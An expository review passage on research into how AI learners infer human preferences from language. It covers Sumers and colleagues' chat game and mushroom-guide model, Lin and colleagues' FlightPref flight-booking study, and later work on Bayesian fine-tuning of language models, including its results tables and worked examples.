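Sumers and colleagues call the program described so far the literal learner. Before each round, it draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and takes whichever of the 124 options scores highest under those weights. A learner that is still unsure about yellow circles will therefore sometimes try them.

The program handles remarks without emotional words poorly. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" or "top left", which VADER scores at or near zero. The equation treats a zero like any other measurement, so the program learns with confidence that pink circles are worth about nothing. If the teacher then says that pink circles are high valued, with a sentiment of 13, the estimate rises to only 6.4, half of what it would have been without the first remark.

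The pragmatic learner adds two rules to the literal one. Sumers and colleagues base both on Grice's maxims.

Under one rule, a neutral remark counts as positive, with a sentiment of 15. People keep things short, so a teacher who writes "pink circles" presumably means they are good. The two remarks about pink circles would then give an estimate of 13.9.

The other rule concerns what the teacher leaves out. After each update, the program makes a second one, with a sentiment of −30, on all the features that the remark didn't target. The reasoning is that a teacher mentions what matters, so anything unmentioned is probably not worth collecting. The −30 came from a grid search, which tries many values and keeps the one that works best.

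The pragmatic learner in this game uses these rules instead of a model of the speaker. It applies the same two adjustments to every remark, whereas the pragmatic listener of the Rational Speech Acts model compares what the speaker said with what she could have said. Sumers and colleagues describe their approach as a simpler heuristic than recursive reasoning, and suggest pragmatics based on theory of mind as an improvement.

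The difference affects what the learner infers about things the speaker doesn't mention. In the earlier example, the owner complained about the kitchen but not the hour, and a pragmatic listener concluded that the hour probably bothered her less. By the same reasoning, "yellow is bad" should raise the learner's estimates for pink and blue. But the pragmatic learner in the game lowers them, just as it would after "yellow is good".

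### The network

The third learner is a small neural network that is given no rules about feedback. It receives the teacher's words and a count of the objects the learner collected, and outputs nine values, one for each combination of colour and shape. Sumers and colleagues compare its training to preparing a cleaning robot in the factory, before it meets its owner.

The network turns each word into a list of 30 numbers and averages these lists across the message. It appends the object counts to the average and passes the result through one hidden layer of 128 units. It trains on rounds from the human games to predict the true object values.

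Most of those rounds were successful, so a network could have scored fairly well by assuming that whatever the learner collected was good. To prevent this, the researchers discarded successful rounds until there were as many successful as unsuccessful ones, which left 388 rounds from 98 teachers. They then replayed each round under all 36 versions of the colours and shapes, changing the words in the message to match, which produced nearly 14,000 examples. They always tested the network on teachers and versions that were not in its training data.

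The network learned to treat different kinds of feedback differently without being told that the kinds existed. A word such as "pink" changed its estimate for pink objects regardless of what the learner had collected, whereas praise and criticism changed its estimates for the collected objects. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that their division into sentiment and target reflects how people give feedback.

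The network mishandles negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad", which the researchers attribute to its averaging of words. An average ignores word order, so the network can't distinguish "pink is good, yellow is bad" from "yellow is good, pink is bad". The literal learner can, because it splits the message at the comma and scores each half separately.

### The test with live teachers

For the main test, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new teachers through Prolific, another online recruitment service, and paired each with one of the three programs as the learner. They also ran each program on the messages from the original human games. In these replays, the teacher had been writing to someone else and couldn't react to the program's mistakes.

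The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over all ten rounds, including the early ones, when the learner knew little or nothing.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers | Number of live teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 |

The pragmatic learner did best of the three programs in both the live games and the replays. In a statistical comparison that combines the two, it beat the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and the network by 11.5 points (3.7 to 19.4). Its lead over the literal learner was about the same in the live games, where the teachers were new people from a different website, as in the replays. This suggests that the lead was not limited to the data used to choose the programs' settings.

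The literal learner's lead over the network is less clear. It finished 3.8 points ahead, but the interval runs from 4.3 points behind to 11.8 ahead. The two were practically tied in the live games, so the lead comes from the replays. Sumers and colleagues also report that the literal and pragmatic learners together beat the network (p < 0.001), but any advantage in the live games comes from the pragmatic learner, since the literal one had none there.

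All three programs scored higher with live teachers than in the replays. The analysis showed no overall effect of live teaching, but programs with live teachers improved faster from round to round (p = 0.02), probably because a live teacher can see what the program has misunderstood and correct it.

The pragmatic learner's 42.8 is close to the human learners' 44.3, and Sumers and colleagues describe this as near-human performance. However, people and programs didn't play under the same conditions. The game showed both players the score after each round, so a human learner who had just lost 12 points knew that something in the last corner was bad before the teacher gave any feedback. The researchers had found that they needed to show the score to keep people engaged, and they note that it gave humans information the programs lacked. The programs had a different advantage, because they chose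 the best of 124 options instantly while people had eight seconds and a set of arrow keys. The two groups of participants also came from different recruitment websites. It is hard to say whether these differences favored the people or the programs overall.

### Which kind of feedback helped

In a separate test, Sumers and colleagues drew rounds at random from the human games and gave each program the messages one at a time. After each message, the program played 100 new levels. They then repeated the test separately for each kind of feedback. They report no score for the network on instructions.

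| Learner | All feedback | Evaluative only | Descriptive only | Imperative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |

The two pragmatic rules helped with every kind of feedback. They helped most with descriptions, adding 17.6 points, because a description names few features and the rule about unmentioned features therefore applies to more of them. Instructions were by far the least useful, as one would expect if the program gives every object in a corner the same credit.

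The network did better than the literal learner here, although the two had tied in the live games and the literal learner had done better in the replays. Sumers and colleagues suggest that mixing messages from many teachers evens out individual quirks, which particularly helps the network. They also see the change in ranking as a reason to test such systems with people in live interactions.

The learners did surprisingly well with praise and criticism alone. The literal learner scored 38.7 with them and 40.6 with descriptions, and the network did slightly better with them than with descriptions. This test may understate the value of descriptions, though, because the praise came with rounds that human learners had played, and teachers praised most when the learner was already doing well. A program given "Good job" about such a round in effect receives a labeled demonstration of good play.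 A program that starts from nothing with a live teacher has to make good choices itself before the teacher praises it.

### How much of this is pragmatic inference

The results show that a learner can do better by going beyond the literal content of a remark. They are weaker evidence for the particular reasoning Grice described. The reported scores combine the two rules, so each rule's contribution is unknown. The rule for neutral remarks may partly be compensating for a weakness in VADER, which looks for emotional words and finds none in "pink circles". A better sentiment analyzer might score that remark as positive without relying on Grice's maxims.

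The rule about unmentioned features might also help for a reason that has little to do with teachers. The literal learner draws its weights at random, so it keeps trying objects that no feedback has mentioned. The rule prevents this by marking those objects down. With only ten rounds and time for one corner in each, a learner that has identified one good kind of object can do fairly well by going to the corner with the most of it. One could separate the two explanations by giving the literal learner the same tendency to stick with objects that feedback has mentioned and checking whether the gap closes.

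Sumers's later work treats the two approaches separately. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, in Princeton University's *Ted Sumers FPO* (2024), describes a computational model of speakers that covers both commands and teaching. It then introduces learning from fully natural language as a further problem, with sentiment analysis and the network as two ways to approach it. The chat game allows unrestricted language but relies on a cruder account of why people say what they say.

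### The missing scalar learner

None of the three programs interprets the feedback as purely scalar. It would have been easy to build one that did, by scoring the sentiment as before and always using the collected objects as the target.

The scalar reading would probably do badly. Suppose the learner picks up only yellow circles, and the teacher explains that light-blue squares are valuable. The scalar reading would treat the positive sentiment as praise and raise the estimated value of yellow circles to 12.7. Teachers gave most of their descriptions early, when learners were playing poorly, so mistakes like this would have been common. Nobody measured how much they would have hurt performance.

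A learner that sees only the score after each round would be a fairer comparison, since the score is never ambiguous in this way. But each round gives only one total, so the learner would need at least nine well-chosen rounds of a ten-round game to work out all nine values. A teacher who says "yellow is bad" settles three of the nine in one message. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes this kind of advantage in training language models, arguing that a scalar reward captures far less information than a verbal critique.

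The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) says the game validated the importance of more complex models that can use richer feedback. The experiments do show that some ways of using language work better than others. But they don't compare learning with and without chat, because every program had the full text of the messages, and the human learners, who had both the text and the score, always played with the chat on.

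## Flight booking: what a request reveals beyond the choice

Instructions were the rarest and least useful kind of feedback in the chat game, but people who use an assistant usually begin with one. When a customer tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight", the assistant should first book that flight. If it will book more flights for her, it should also work out why she wanted this one.

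In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) treat her request as two pieces of evidence. She preferred this flight to the others on offer, which limits what her preferences can be. She also identified it by its airline when she could have said "the expensive flight", which suggests the airline matters to her.

### Commands that state the whole goal

Earlier systems used only the first piece of evidence. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) trained a learner on English commands paired with demonstrations of them, so that it could turn a command into a reward function. Most systems at the time turned commands into sequences of actions, which often fit only one situation. The learned rewards also worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions.

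*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) did this with a neural network that takes images of simulated houses as input. For a command like "go to the fruit bowl", the reward function can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in every house even though the route to the bowl differs.

The network learns by inverse reinforcement learning from ten demonstrations of each task, with a command attached to each reward. At each training step, the software computes the best behaviour under the current reward. It then raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator did more often than the computed behaviour and lowers it for whatever the demonstrator did less often.

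In houses that were not in the training data, a planner that used the learned rewards and knew the layout of the house succeeded on 36.4% of tasks. A network that learned to copy the best actions directly succeeded on 8.5%. When the robot had to use the learned rewards to find its way by trial and error, success fell to 8.0%, or 14.9% with hints that required knowing the layout.

Lin and colleagues point out that such systems in effect assume people's words reveal their rewards only by identifying behaviour. The systems map a command to a demonstrated route, then infer the reward from that route. This loses little information with "go to the fruit bowl", because the command states the whole goal. But a JetBlue flight also has a price, an arrival time and a number of stops, and the customer may care about any of them.

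### A speaker with two aims

Lin and colleagues give the speaker two aims. She wants the assistant to book the right flight now, and she wants it to learn her preferences so that it can book the right flight later. In the notation of the earlier sections, with u for the utterance, w for her weights and O for the set of flights on offer, the probability that she says u is

P(u | w, O) = α · P_action(u | w, O) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

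P_action is the probability that she says u if she only wants the right flight booked. It has two steps. She settles on a flight, and then she chooses words that would lead a listener to that flight:

P_action(u | w, O) = Σₓ P_refer(u | x, O) · P_best(x | w, O)

The sum runs over the flights x. P_best has the same form as the designer model in inverse reward design, in which better options are exponentially more likely. People in the experiment nearly always asked for their best flight, so the researchers assumed they always do, which leaves one term in the sum. P_refer is higher for words that make a simple listener more likely to choose flight x.

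P_reward is the probability that she says u if she only wants to describe her preferences. It does not depend on the flights on offer.

The weight α measures what Lin and colleagues call the speaker's nearsightedness. At α = 1 she cares only about today's booking, and at α = 0 she cares only about describing what she likes. Other researchers have directly studied how far ahead speakers look, or their horizon.

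Like the pragmatic listener, the assistant applies Bayes' rule to this speaker model to get a probability for each possible set of weights. It uses these probabilities as its prior for the next request.

### The JetBlue flight, feature by feature

Suppose the JetBlue flight is the most expensive one on offer and also arrives the latest.

The flight she wants is on JetBlue, and she chose to mention the airline, so the assistant can be fairly confident that she likes JetBlue.

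Her choice of flight and her wording give conflicting evidence about price. The flight she asked for is expensive, so a learner that looked only at the flight would suspect that she likes spending money. But a customer who wanted an expensive flight could have said so. Lin and colleagues conclude that the assistant should remain unsure about price, because she may like cheap flights and have accepted the fare to get the airline.

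She didn't mention the arrival time, so her choice of flight is the only evidence of when she prefers to arrive. It weakly suggests that she likes arriving late, or at least that she doesn't mind it enough to give up JetBlue.

A smaller case with made-up numbers shows how the formula handles this. There are two flights, an expensive JetBlue one and a cheap Delta one. Price counts as 1 for the expensive flight and 0 for the cheap one, so a negative weight means that she prefers to pay less. The assistant considers four kinds of customer equally likely:

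| Customer | Weight on JetBlue | Weight on price | Flight she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | JetBlue |
| B | 0 | 1 | JetBlue |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | JetBlue |
| D | 0.5 | −1 | Delta |

If customers care only about today's booking, "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" work equally well for A, B and C, so each would say "JetBlue" half the time. D would never say it, because she wants the other flight. Now suppose customers care only about describing their preferences, and mention each one in proportion to its strength. Then A always mentions JetBlue, B never does, C does two thirds of the time, and D does a third of the time.

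After "I'd like the JetBlue flight", the assistant's probabilities are as follows.

| Customer | Action only (α = 1) | Reward only (α = 0) | Both (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.33 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Suppose tomorrow there are two JetBlue flights, one cheap and one expensive. The action-only learner's average weight on price is +0.17, so it books the expensive one. The combined learner's average is −0.12, so it books the cheap one. Before she spoke, the average was −0.125. From her request, the combined learner inferred a lot about airlines and almost nothing about price, which is the result Lin and colleagues want.

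The 0.10 for customer D comes from adding the two aims together. The formula treats each utterance as coming either from a speaker who wants a booking or from one who describes her tastes without regard to today's flights, so it allows a customer who wants the Delta flight to ask for the JetBlue one. A speaker who tried to satisfy both aims with every sentence would never do that.

### FlightPref

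To test the model, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called FlightPref. They paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with one playing a customer and the other a booking assistant. Each pair played six games of six rounds, with new preferences for each game. The preferences were eight weights on features such as airline, price and number of stops. Each weight was drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and only the customer could see the weights.

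In the first round, both players see three flights and the customer describes the one she wants. Each later round has three new flights, and the assistant can either choose one without help or ask for another description. A correct choice earns 25 points, a wrong one loses 100, and asking loses 20, so guessing is better than asking only when the assistant is at least 64% sure of being right. Both players gain when the assistant doesn't need to ask, so the customer has a reason to describe more than the flight she currently wants.

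The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances, about three per game. Some customers described only the flight, as in "i like the flight that is $64". Others tried to list all of their preferences, and many did some of both, as in "one stop that is short".

The researchers set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for testing. The players understood each other best in these games, so their requests are probably clearer than an ordinary customer's.

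The model starts from a simple listener and a simple speaker. The researchers trained both on the remaining games, using BERT, an early language model, to turn sentences into numbers. The listener takes a request and picks one of the three flights, correctly 74% of the time. The speaker takes a set of weights and estimates which sentences a customer with those weights would use. Because many sentences describe the flight more than the customer's tastes, the researchers also fitted a speaker during training that is given only the chosen flight, and estimated which of the two speakers better explained each sentence.

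Goodman and Frank left open where a listener gets its list of things the speaker might have said. Lin and colleagues use the short sentences without digits that other customers produced in the training games. This works for a game in which everyone talks about the same eight features, but an assistant with broader duties would need a much longer list.

### What the words and the flights contribute

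In the main test, each learner read the requests in a game one at a time. After each request, the researchers used the learner's average estimate of the weights to choose a flight from each of 1,000 randomly generated sets of three. The score is the share of sets in which that flight was also the best one under the true weights.

| Learner | Accuracy on unseen sets |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
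| Action only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Better of the two single readings in each round | 62.9% |

The combined learner beat both of the others (p < 0.05). The abstract reports a 12% relative improvement over learners that treat language only as a description of actions, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Inferring preferences from the words alone accounts for 5.0 of those points, and adding the flights accounts for the other 1.3.

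For comparison, Lin and colleagues calculated the score of a learner that knows some of the customer's eight weights exactly and nothing about the others. This learner scores 51.5% if it knows two weights, 60.2% if it knows three and 64.7% if it knows four. The combined learner therefore does about as well as one that knows three.

An accuracy of 59.1% is a real improvement over random guessing, but it is not enough for the assistant to book flights unsupervised. In the game, an assistant that always guessed at that accuracy would lose about 26 points a round, while one that always asked would lose 20. An assistant could do better by guessing only when it was confident.

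The words helped most at the start of a game. People tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, so a single sentence can reveal the weights that matter most. The chosen flight reveals much less at first, because many different sets of weights would have led to it.

In later requests, the customer tends to repeat herself. Someone who hates American Airlines will mention it in the first request and again in the third, from which the learner gains little. But every new set of flights gives the learner new comparisons. If she wants flight x, her weights must score x at least as high as each of the other two flights, and this constrains all eight weights, including ones she never mentions. The combined learner's lead over the action-only learner therefore tended to shrink with more requests, while its lead over the reward-only learner grew, becoming statistically significant at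 five or more requests. Few games had that many, so the researchers had to pool those with five and six.

In one round, a customer's words gave information about her preferences on price and stops, while the flight she wanted suggested that she liked late arrivals, which she had not mentioned. The combined learner inferred all three preferences.

The 62.9% score comes from a learner that uses whichever of the two single readings is more accurate in each round. No real assistant could do this, since it would have to know the true weights to tell which reading was better. But the score does show that a fixed α of 0.5 could be improved on. Lin and colleagues suggest that future systems could choose the reading based on the utterance or on what they know about the user.

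It may be hard to tell from the wording alone how useful the chosen flight will be compared with the words. The flight was most useful, relative to the words, after "the cheaper the better", which sounds like a general preference. The words were most useful, relative to the flight, in a long message in which the customer rejected two airlines, asked for two others, and explained why long stopovers suited her. Both messages describe preferences, and the main difference is how much they cover. A learner that sorted requests into instructions and descriptions by their grammar would group them together.

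Some of the remaining errors come from misunderstanding the request. When the researchers skipped the rounds in which the simple listener picked the wrong flight, the combined learner's lead over the reward-only learner after six requests grew from 2 points to 6. They note that a booking site could get the same benefit by letting customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

### Taking the pragmatics out

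An appendix tests whether the learner needs a model of the speaker or can go straight from the sentence to the weights. One alternative used the trained speaker's scores but compared them across sets of weights instead of across sentences. Another used a network trained from the start to predict weights from sentences. They scored 53.6% and 52.7%, against 59.1% for the pragmatic learner.

Neither version compares the customer's words with others she could have used. A customer with five strong preferences could have mentioned several things, so if she says only "JetBlue", that suggests she cares mainly about the airline.

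The size of the gain is a little unclear. The appendix describes a test of the reward-only learner, but the 59.1% is the combined learner's score in the main results. If the reward-only score of 57.8% is the right comparison, the gain is 4 to 5 points instead of 5 to 6.

P_reward comes from a speaker model that learned which sentences go with which preferences. Lin and colleagues made a second attempt to add pragmatics, using a speaker model that chooses its words by working out what a listener would conclude from them about the speaker's preferences, but this brought no improvement. One possible reason is that the simpler model learned from people who were already choosing their words for a listener, so its estimates included much of that reasoning.

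They also did not expect pragmatic reasoning to matter for the action-only learner. With three flights to choose from, there is little doubt about which one the customer means.

The customers in these results were players given made-up preferences on a screen, and they were as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones. Real customers mostly prefer to pay less. An assistant that assumed this from the start would need fewer requests, but it might also learn less from hearing "the cheap one".

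### Flight choice without words

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the flight task to test whether chatbot-style language models can learn a user's preferences over several rounds. The study kept the five possible weights but cut the features to four: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It replaced the human customers with 624 simulated users, one for every combination of weights except complete indifference (5⁴ − 1). In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and the user tells it which one she prefers.

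The evidence in this task is the user's choices, not her words. She answers in a fixed form, such as "I prefer Flight 2", whatever her reasons. A speaker model can't help here, because she never chooses between descriptions such as "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight". The task matches the action-only half of FlightPref, except that the assistant doesn't have to work out which flight she means. It is close to the booking site that Lin and colleagues had suggested, where customers click, but without the descriptions.

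There are only 624 possible users, so a program can do the inference exactly. The Bayesian Assistant starts by treating them all as equally likely, rules out those who would have chosen a different flight, and recommends according to the average weights of the rest. On 100 new sets of flights, it was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

The language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after both one and five rounds, barely better than chance. The best model tested, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%. People who played the assistant for a subset of the users improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds.

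Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations. In one set of examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended what the Bayesian Assistant would have, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 38% | 37% |
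| Trained on correct answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 76% | 75% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses made better training data than the correct answers. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the user wants, so a model trained on correct answers has to learn to produce answers it cannot infer. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on the evidence so far, so a model can learn how they change as more comes in. Qiu and colleagues had expected this kind of effect.

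The training carried over to other tasks. One was web shopping with real products, where there are too many possible preferences for an exact Bayesian program. Gemma scored 54% on it before training, 61% after training on correct flights and 73% after training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to state their flight preferences and then choose among flights. Every method was less accurate with them than with the simulated users, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The Bayesian Assistant is especially vulnerable to this, since one careless choice makes it permanently rule out the user's true weights. The models that had learned to imitate it did better.

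The untrained models did surprisingly well with real people, though they did not improve from round to round. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good performance to people's predictable tastes, such as preferring cheaper flights. Knowing these tastes does not help a model with simulated users whose tastes are random, or on FlightPref.

The models in this study were small or are now dated, and the researchers leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit from the same training.

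### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model that recommends the right flights may or may not keep anything like an estimate of the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues asked the untrained Gemma to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and had an ordinary program pick flights from the ratings. Accuracy rose from 37% to 48%, so the model had picked up information about the user that it was not using in its own recommendations.

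*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the same trained models, concentrating on Gemma. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses agreed with the assistant on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it put an average probability of 52% on the assistant's second choice and 17% on its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

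The researchers then fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to read the assistant's beliefs about the user from the models' internal activity. This worked for both trained models but not for the untrained one. It worked mainly from the middle layers onward, and better for the model trained on guesses.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also tested whether changing a model's beliefs changed its recommendations. To make a model believe, for example, that the user liked low prices, they averaged its internal activity over 500 conversations in which the assistant was especially sure of this. They then blended the average into the model's activity in a new conversation. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a model whose recommendations ignored the change would score about 0.5. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77 and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52.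 A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

When the two models swapped beliefs, both scored 0.61. This was an improvement for the model trained on correct answers, so its own beliefs were worse than the other model's. But it still scored well below the 0.77 that the other model had reached with the same beliefs, so it was also worse at acting on beliefs.

In a final test, the Bayesian Assistant's formula chose the flight using the beliefs read out of each model. Agreement with the assistant rose from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses, and by 9 points, to 78%, for the model trained on correct answers. The first model was already choosing about as well as its beliefs about the user allowed, and most of its remaining errors came from those beliefs. The second model's beliefs contained information about the user that its recommendations did not fully use.

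## Mushroom-picking advice: instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

How much a customer explains about her tastes probably depends on how many more flights she expects the assistant to book. Lin and colleagues gave their model a weight for this, α, and set it to a half for everyone. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues' main variable is the horizon, H, which is the number of choices the listener will make with the advice.

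In the mushroom-picking example, a guide who walks beside a tourist can point to a mushroom and tell him to take it. A guide who teaches a class beforehand has to explain how to recognise good mushrooms, because the tourist will be alone when he finds them.

### The mushrooms and the messages

The game has nine mushrooms, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 points and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and solid add nothing, so a spotted green mushroom is worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. A tourist picks one mushroom from a patch of three different ones, and there are 84 possible patches. A tourist who knew all the values would average 1.75 points a patch, and one who picked at random would average 0.

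The guide knows the values and can see the first patch but not the later ones. She gives one piece of advice, which the tourist uses in H patches.

An instruction names a mushroom, as in "take the spotted red one". Sumers and colleagues call it a partial policy because a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and an instruction covers only the patches that contain the named mushroom. In other patches, a literal listener picks at random.

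A description tells the listener about the reward function by giving the value of one feature, as in "blue is −2". A literal listener accepts that value, still assumes an average of 0 for the other features, and usually picks the mushroom with the highest expected value. If one mushroom's expected value is a point higher than another's, he is about 20 times as likely to pick it.

### Why the best message changes

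The guide chooses her words for the points they will earn the tourist:

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the average reward the tourist gets in the visible patch s after hearing u, and U_future is his average reward over all the patches he might visit later. At H = 1, only the visible patch matters. At H = 4 it makes up a quarter of the total, and its share shrinks towards zero as H grows. Like the designer in inverse reward design, the speaker picks a message with probability proportional to exp(β · U). Unlike the customer in Lin and colleagues' model, she weighs both present and future rewards in every message.

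Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The table gives the points per patch that a literal listener would earn from four true messages.

| Message | First patch | Later patches | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
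| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

The instruction gets the tourist the best mushroom in the first patch. But any given mushroom appears in only a third of the patches, and in the others he has to guess. Telling him about green doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushroom, but 64 of the 84 patches do have one.

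Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly perfect speaker in their example patch and found the same progression. At short horizons she pointed to the spotted red mushroom, at longer ones she warned about blue, and eventually she settled on green. Their earlier workshop paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, introduced the idea using only simulations. In those simulations, speakers who could give both instructions and descriptions gave only descriptions once H was above 2.

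At short horizons, the advantage of instructions grows with the number of mushrooms in the patch. With three mushrooms, a description can often single out the best one, so descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even at H = 1. This gets harder with more mushrooms, while an instruction can always name the right one.

The model also fits the chat game, where every round had a new layout and teachers rarely gave instructions.

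### Working backwards from the advice

A pragmatic listener inverts this model of the guide. If he knows her horizon, he applies Bayes' rule:

P(w | u, s, H) ∝ P(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

This is inverse reward design with a message in place of the proxy reward. In practice he rarely knows H. He could assume that H is 1, and take her words to be about the patch in front of them. He could assume a longer horizon, and take them as general advice. Or he could treat H as another unknown and add up the possibilities:

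P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

A smaller, made-up game shows the difference. The first patch has a spotted mushroom worth 2 and a plain one worth 0. Every later patch has a green mushroom and a plain one. Green is worth +2, 0 or −2, and only the guide knows which. She can say "take the spotted one" or "green is +2". Her horizon is 1 or 4. All six combinations of green's value and her horizon are equally likely at the start, and β is 3.

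If the speaker's horizon is 1, the instruction earns 2 points. The description earns 1, because the tourist still has to guess in the first patch. She gives the instruction 95% of the time, whatever the value of green.

If the speaker's horizon is 4 and green is worth 2, the instruction yields an average reward of (2 + 3 × 1)/4 = 1.25 per patch, since the tourist picks the green mushroom by chance in half of the later patches. The description yields (1 + 3 × 2)/4 = 1.75, so the speaker now gives the instruction only 18% of the time.

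| Value of green | Chance of the instruction, H = 1 | Chance of the instruction, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose the listener hears "take the spotted one". The chances in the H = 1 column add up to about 2.86 and those in the H = 4 column to 1.81, so the probability that the speaker's horizon is 1 is 2.86/4.67, or 0.61. If he hears "green is +2" instead, the same calculation with the remaining chances gives a probability of 0.89 that her horizon is 4. Whether she gives an instruction or a description is therefore evidence about how far ahead she was looking.

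Each listener then has an average estimate of what green is worth.

| Listener | After "take the spotted one" | After "green is +2" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0 | +2 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes H = 4 | −0.85 | +1.30 |
| Infers H | −0.33 | +1.16 |

The listener who assumes H = 4 infers from the instruction that green is probably bad, because a guide who had the later patches in mind and liked green would probably have said so. This is a good inference if she did have those patches in mind. If she was thinking only about the first patch, her silence about green is not a reason to think it is bad, just as an engineer's silence about lava is not a reason to think she doesn't mind it.

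Suppose green is really worth 2 and her horizon was 1. In each later patch, the literal listener takes the green mushroom half the time, the listener who assumed H = 4 takes it 7% of the time, and the one who inferred H takes it 27%. Inferring the horizon reduces the mistake in this case but doesn't remove it. The workshop simulations used the full game, with more horizons and messages. There, too, a listener who assumed too long a horizon did worse than a literal one. Inferring H made the listener more cautious and avoided this loss.

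The listener who assumes H = 1 makes the opposite mistake. He reasons that a guide who cared only about the first patch would have no reason to mention green, so he treats the description as an error and learns nothing from it.

### Ninety-nine guides

To test the model on people, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants through Prolific to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists. Guides could see the patch the tourist was about to visit, and his itinerary showed zero, one or three further patches that they could not see (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). They chose their advice from menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out what the tourists picked. They sent 2,772 messages in total, 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions.

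Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit (H = 1) and descriptions when he had more. Their choices changed sharply between H = 1 and H = 2 (p < 0.001) but only slightly between H = 2 and H = 4 (p = 0.04). Nearly everyone used both kinds of message.

The researchers then gave each message to several listeners. The future reward in the table is the average number of points a listener would earn per patch, over all 84 patches, after hearing one message.

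In a longer test, the listener kept learning from the mushrooms it picked. It started with the beliefs it had formed from the message, made 25 picks, and saw a noisy score after each. Regret is the total number of points it lost by not always picking the best mushroom available, so lower is better.

| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
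| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every pragmatic listener beat the literal one. Inferring H gave slightly more future reward than knowing it, a difference of 0.01 that is statistically significant but has little practical importance. Sumers and colleagues take it as a sign that people didn't follow the theory exactly, even when the experiment set the horizon for them. For example, a participant guiding a tourist who will visit only one patch might still offer a general tip. A listener who knows that H is 1 would have trouble learning from that tip, as in the smaller game, while one who infers H would conclude that the guide had a longer horizon in mind.

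The order changes for regret, where knowing H is better (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that having to infer H leaves the listener with more uncertainty. Advice taken literally, without pragmatic inference, reduced regret by 1.91 points compared with no advice, and inferring the horizon reduced it by another 0.68.

The researchers tried every whole number from 1 to 10 for β on the same messages and chose 3, which worked best for the listeners that know or infer H. Across that range, the listener that infers H scored between 0.85 and 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the literal listener, so the tuning doesn't explain that lead. The tuning may explain some of that listener's lead over the listeners with a fixed horizon, since the researchers didn't tune β for them.

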